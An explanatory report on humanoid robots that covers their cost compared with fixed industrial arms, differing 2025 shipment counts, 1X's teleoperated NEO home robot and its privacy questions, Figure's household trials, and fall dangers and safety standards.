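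Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to the IFR. Amazon passed a million robots in its warehouses the same year, nearly all of them on wheels or fixed in place.

BMW could have used a fixed arm, like the ones that welded the parts, instead of Figure's humanoid to load sheet metal for welding. Such an arm repeats its movements to within a fraction of a millimetre. But it would need a fence, a programmer, and either racks that hold the metal in known positions or cameras to find it, while the humanoid could use the existing racks.

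The better choice depends on how long the job will last. If a fixed cell costs F_c to install and r_c an hour to run, and a humanoid costs F_h to train and r_h an hour for the same output, the fixed cell becomes cheaper after

H = (F_c − F_h) / (r_h − r_c)

hours of work. Suppose the cell costs $150,000 to install and $3 an hour to run. A humanoid costs $20,000 to train and $36 an hour, as in the earlier example of a robot at half human speed. The fixed cell then wins after about 3,900 hours, or two years of single shifts. If cheaper robots and hands reduced the $36 to $9, the humanoid would stay ahead for over 21,000 hours, or nearly 11 years. These prices are assumptions, but they show why the hourly cost matters so much. At $36 a humanoid is worth considering only for short runs, and there it may still cost more than a worker.

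Hands matter as much as legs. Gemini Robotics 2 did better with plain grippers than with five-fingered hands. It sorted varied tools into kits 78.9% of the time with grippers, but screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts with Apollo 2's hands, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The 96% at Mercedes-Benz came from a later model handling identical metal brackets, which a gripper on a fixed arm could probably do as well.

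BMW seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about legs. For its next trial, at its Leipzig plant, it chose AEON, a humanoid with wheels for feet made by the Swedish company Hexagon. Wheeled humanoids keep two arms at human height, which helps at workstations built for people, but give up walking, the skill that improved fastest in simulation.

### How many humanoids, and who buys them

Estimates of the number of humanoids sold in 2025 range from about 13,000 to over 20,000, partly because research firms count different things, such as robots built or robots delivered.

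| What was counted | World total, 2025 | AgiBot | Unitree | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots built (Interact Analysis) | Over 20,000 | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 | Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) |
| Robots installed | 16,000 | Nearly 32% of the total, or about 5,100 | | Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* |
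| Robots delivered (Omdia) | 13,317 | 5,168 | 4,200 | All About Industries |
| Robots shipped (IDC, and Unitree for itself) | | About 5,200 | Over 5,500 | CGTN (2026) |

Two Chinese companies lead every count of humanoids supplied. AgiBot, founded in Shanghai in 2023, and Unitree, which began with four-legged robots, together supplied roughly half of the world's humanoids or more. UBTech delivered about 1,000. Sources differ by 1,300 on how many Unitree supplied, which is enough to change which company came first.

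The totals also mix very different machines. Only 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 robots were full-size, according to CGTN. Many of the others are too small to lift a car part or reach the top shelf of a rack.

In *Humanoid robot production surges*, Wang (2026), an analyst at Interact Analysis, estimates that about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 were used in real-world applications, compared with a few dozen robots in 2024. That 10% is around 2,000 robots, and Wiley Industry News reports that most of them were in small proofs of concept. China's car makers alone installed nearly 40 times as many conventional robots in 2025.

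Entertainment and commercial performances took the largest share of humanoid shipments in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by CGTN. Research and education came next, then data collection, then exhibitions and reception desks. Manufacturing and warehousing came last. This order makes sense because the robots dance far better than they handle objects, and laboratories buy them to work on their faults.

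Several of UBTech's large orders in 2025 were for data-collection centres, some with local government backing. These centres buy humanoids so that operators can record training data with them, and developers use the recordings to build robots they hope to sell to factories. The recordings may prove valuable, but the sales depend on a belief that humanoids will be useful later, and would stop if that belief faded.

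Production is still growing quickly. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in February 2026 that he expected to ship between 10,000 and 20,000 humanoids that year, two to four times the 2025 figure. A better sign of demand from industry is a customer ordering more robots after a trial. Toyota tested Digit for a year at its plant in Canada and then signed up for seven, according to New Market Pitch.

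## Humanoids in the home: 1X's NEO

1X, a robot maker backed by OpenAI, is selling a humanoid named NEO to private households. It opened orders in October 2025 and promised the first deliveries in 2026. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as upcoming on 3 November 2026. No accounts from owners are available, so the evidence about NEO consists of 1X's statements and what journalists saw when they tried it. The best measurements of a humanoid doing housework come from Figure, whose robot is not yet an ordinary household product.

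### Price and deliveries

Customers can reserve a NEO with a $200 deposit, then either buy it for $20,000 with priority delivery or rent it for $499 a month with later delivery, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. Customers outside the US have to wait until 2027. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) adds that renters must commit to six months. Rental payments would reach the purchase price after about 40 months.

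NEO is about 168 centimetres tall and weighs about 30 kilograms. It has a soft body, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge.

1X builds the robot in Hayward, California, where it wants to make 10,000 in the first year. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the first ones went to 1X's own laboratory and test homes. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X planned to reach private customers by the end of 2026. Many in the industry thought that was too soon. Investors and founders had told Sifted that it would take years to make robots safe for somewhere as messy as a home.

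### Who does the chores

1X says that NEO operates autonomously by default. From the first day it should open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night, according to The Robot Report. For a chore NEO can't do alone, the owner books a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely. Owners can also steer it with a phone and a virtual-reality headset.

The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the operator, who wore a headset and held controllers, speaking through the robot: "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who watched the Journal's video but did not test the robot, noted that 1X had marked two scenes as autonomous, answering the door and putting away dishes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that everything the video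 labelled as AI was fully autonomous, and said he hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026".

A year later the robot still seemed to depend on its operators. The Russian technology magazine Computerra reported that October, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), that NEO was on sale for $20,000 but worked under the control of a person in a headset. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says NEO's new hands have touch sensing, force control and water resistance, but thinks the robot needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

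In a press release, 1X announced its own step towards that autonomy, a "world model" that predicts how a scene will change. 1X says NEO can now produce actions in "countless scenarios", but nobody can check that claim without success rates for specific chores.

1X has at least been open about the operator, which Tesla was not when people controlled Optimus at its events. Such openness is uncommon. Token Runner checked ten of the makers' own videos in October 2026 and found that only three, all from Figure, included a statement that the robot was autonomous. Five had no statement either way, one was partly labelled, and the 1X video had no captions to check.

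Some 1X employees have taken home the heads of defective NEO robots, which appear to work autonomously. In a video that Koetsier describes, someone asks one of these heads to choose a film, and it finds *The Lord of the Rings* on the television and plays it. The task doesn't involve handling objects. It relies on speech recognition, a language model and an internet connection, which digital AI has already supplied.

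### Why a home is harder than a factory

A living room changes constantly, while the bracket bins and production line at Mercedes-Benz stay in place. Figure's *Helix Tidies the Living Room* lists the difficulties as objects in unpredictable places, narrow gaps around furniture, and towels and pillows that change shape as the robot moves them. A factory can widen a gangway or bring parts closer to suit a robot, but few people would rearrange their bedroom for one.

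The robot must also handle different cups, cupboards and door handles in every home. Nobody in the house can retrain it when it fails. Children and pets walk into its path, and a toddler may grab its leg.

Household robots also repeat each task less often. 3,000 attempts without a failure would support a claim of 99.9% reliability. A factory robot can complete that many in about 50 hours, but a household robot that makes two beds a day would need more than four years.

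Figure's trial in 30 homes is the best measure so far of how a humanoid performs in an unfamiliar house. The table lists the success rates and the rules reported in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. The last column gives an estimate of how often each item succeeded, assuming items succeed or fail independently.

| Chore | What counted as success | Success rate | Implied rate per item |
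|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 40% | About 94% per toy |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 62% | About 89% per towel |
| Make the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 67% | About 90% per placement |

At 94% per toy, the robot would leave about one toy on the floor each time, which most parents would accept. The 40% figure therefore understates how useful it would be for that chore. For a chore where one mistake matters, such as carrying glasses, 94% would be far too low.

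It is harder to say how much performance a robot loses in an unfamiliar home. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had to train on data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much task data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). This is progress, but the comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how much one model's performance drops in an unfamiliar home. The simulated X2Real test measures that drop for a single policy, whose success rate fell by more than a third.

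Competitors said the model cannot generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). This is too strong a claim about new homes and objects, but fairer about new chores, because the robot attempted only the three it had trained for. Figure had also rented the houses, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports, so the trial provides little evidence of how the robot would work around a family.

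### The remote operator as a business

1X can sell NEO before the robot can do all the work by itself because a remote operator finishes the chores it can't. 1X trains the next version on recordings of this work, including the motor commands. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes early buyers as people who will help to train the system. 1X is testing the claim by Galbot's Wang that nobody can sell a half-finished robot.

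NEOs under remote control would produce unusually good data. If 10,000 of them each spent an hour a day this way, they would record 3.65 million hours a year in 10,000 different homes, more than three times the size of Human-1M. At an assumed cost of $25 an hour, the operators would cost 1X $91 million a year. The 10,000 renters would pay about $60 million, and 1X would also have to pay for the robots.

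So the business works only if operators do less and less. Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service* expects them to move from doing the chores to catching the unusual cases. The figure that would show this is operator minutes per robot hour. If an operator is busy for m minutes in each hour that the robot works, then

autonomy = 1 − m/60, and one operator can cover at most 60/m robots.

The table assumes a robot that works two hours a day, or 60 hours a month, and the same $25 an hour.

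| Operator minutes per robot hour | Autonomy | Most robots per operator | Operator cost per robot per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 1 | $1,500 |
| 20 | 67% | 3 | $500 |
| 5 | 92% | 12 | $125 |
| 1 | 98% | 60 | $25 |

If an operator has to work 20 minutes of every hour, the operator's pay uses up the entire rent. Weave's laundry robot already needs just five minutes of operator time an hour, but it does only one chore.

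1X has not published an autonomy figure for NEO. The closest are those from Weave and Ultra, whose robots work for businesses. A useful figure for homes would cover the whole fleet, month by month, and count the minutes when an Expert only watches. It would also list the chores, because a company can reduce operator minutes by having the robot do less. For example, a NEO that only opened the door and switched off the lights might be 100% autonomous.

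### A stranger in the house

The operator has to see what the robot sees. 1X lets owners mark rooms that NEO may not enter, and the robot can blur people's faces. These measures help, but blurring faces doesn't hide the letters on the table or the medicine by the bed, and the operator often needs to see such objects clearly to handle them. Unlike a security camera, the robot also lets an operator open drawers. 1X trains on the recordings, so they remain useful to the company after the operator has logged off.

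Buyers may not know they have agreed to let a person look through their robot's cameras. *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger*, a July 2026 episode of Kim Komando's consumer-technology show, warned that the fine print for an $8,000 household robot allows this.

Token Runner cites the head of Zeroth, another robot company, as saying that remote operation will be necessary for safety in homes. An operator could stop a robot from putting a metal bowl in the microwave, but preventing a fall would be harder.

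### Why falls are dangerous

A two-legged robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum. If its motors do nothing, a small lean grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(g/L))

Here θ₀ is the starting lean, L is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. With L at 0.9 metres, a lean of 5 degrees becomes 45 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. By the time a remote operator had noticed and reacted, and the command had crossed the network, the robot would be far into its fall.

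The robot's own controller reacts in time, but its reaction creates a second danger. Brooks explains that a walking robot tries to stay upright by putting a lot of energy into its legs. If it recovers, the legs push against the ground and lose that energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls anyway, its heavy limbs swing at high speed and hit whatever is in the way. A reader of his essay suggested cutting the motors as soon as the robot senses a fall. Brooks answered that by then the energy is already in the limbs, "like an axe falling on you".

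Small humanoids are fairly safe, but Brooks argues that this is little evidence that large ones are. If every length grows by a factor s, the mass grows by s³, and so does the energy needed to move the limbs at the same speed. A robot 50% bigger needs about 3.4 times the energy, and one twice as big needs 8 times. Leg strength grows only with cross-section, or s², so a bigger robot also needs proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass. The energy of a fall grows faster than Brooks's figure because it equals mgh and the height h increases too, so doubling the robot's size multiplies the fall energy by 16.

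Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot while it is walking. He was too close when a Digit fell a few years ago and has not gone near a walking one since. He expects no walking humanoid to be certified to share space with people until someone designs a much safer one.

### Light bodies, soft covers and missing standards

Brooks's scaling rule assumes that a larger robot has the same build as a smaller one, but 1X has given NEO the height of an adult and a much lighter build. Figure's current humanoid, Figure 03, is 173 centimetres tall and weighs 61 kilograms (Fox 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). NEO is only slightly shorter and weighs half as much. In a 0.8-metre drop, Optimus would release 550 joules, Figure 03 about 480 and NEO about 235. Halving the energy is a real improvement, but NEO still weighs more than twice as much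 as a typical toddler.

Both companies also cover the robot in soft material. 1X dresses NEO in a knit suit and shoes, and Figure 03 has washable coverings. Padding works by lengthening the impact. The average force is

F = E / d

where E is the energy and d the distance over which the body comes to rest. If all of NEO's 235 joules went into one blow, stopping within 1 centimetre would take 23,500 newtons, and stopping within 5 centimetres 4,700. Several parts of the robot would share a real impact, so the true forces would be lower, but a thin knit cover adds far less than 5 centimetres. Neither a light body nor padding helps if the robot is carrying a pan of boiling water.

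Safety standards for walking robots are still being developed. A commenter on Brooks's essay, who appears to work for Digit's maker, Agility, wrote that industrial standards need to expand to include humanoids and that work on this was under way. The commenter considered 24 months a conservative estimate for a Digit that could work among people outside its fenced area, but Brooks replied that all such timelines are conservative "until they are not". By 2025 the International Organization for Standardization had begun drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance.

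That estimate covered industrial sites, where staff are trained and employers can keep visitors out. Until it comes true, Agility can rely on separating the robot from people, as it does at GXO. In a house, staying three metres from NEO would mean leaving the kitchen while it did the dishes. Owners could have it work while they are out, but then nobody would be there to see what the operator was looking at, or to pick the robot up if it fell.
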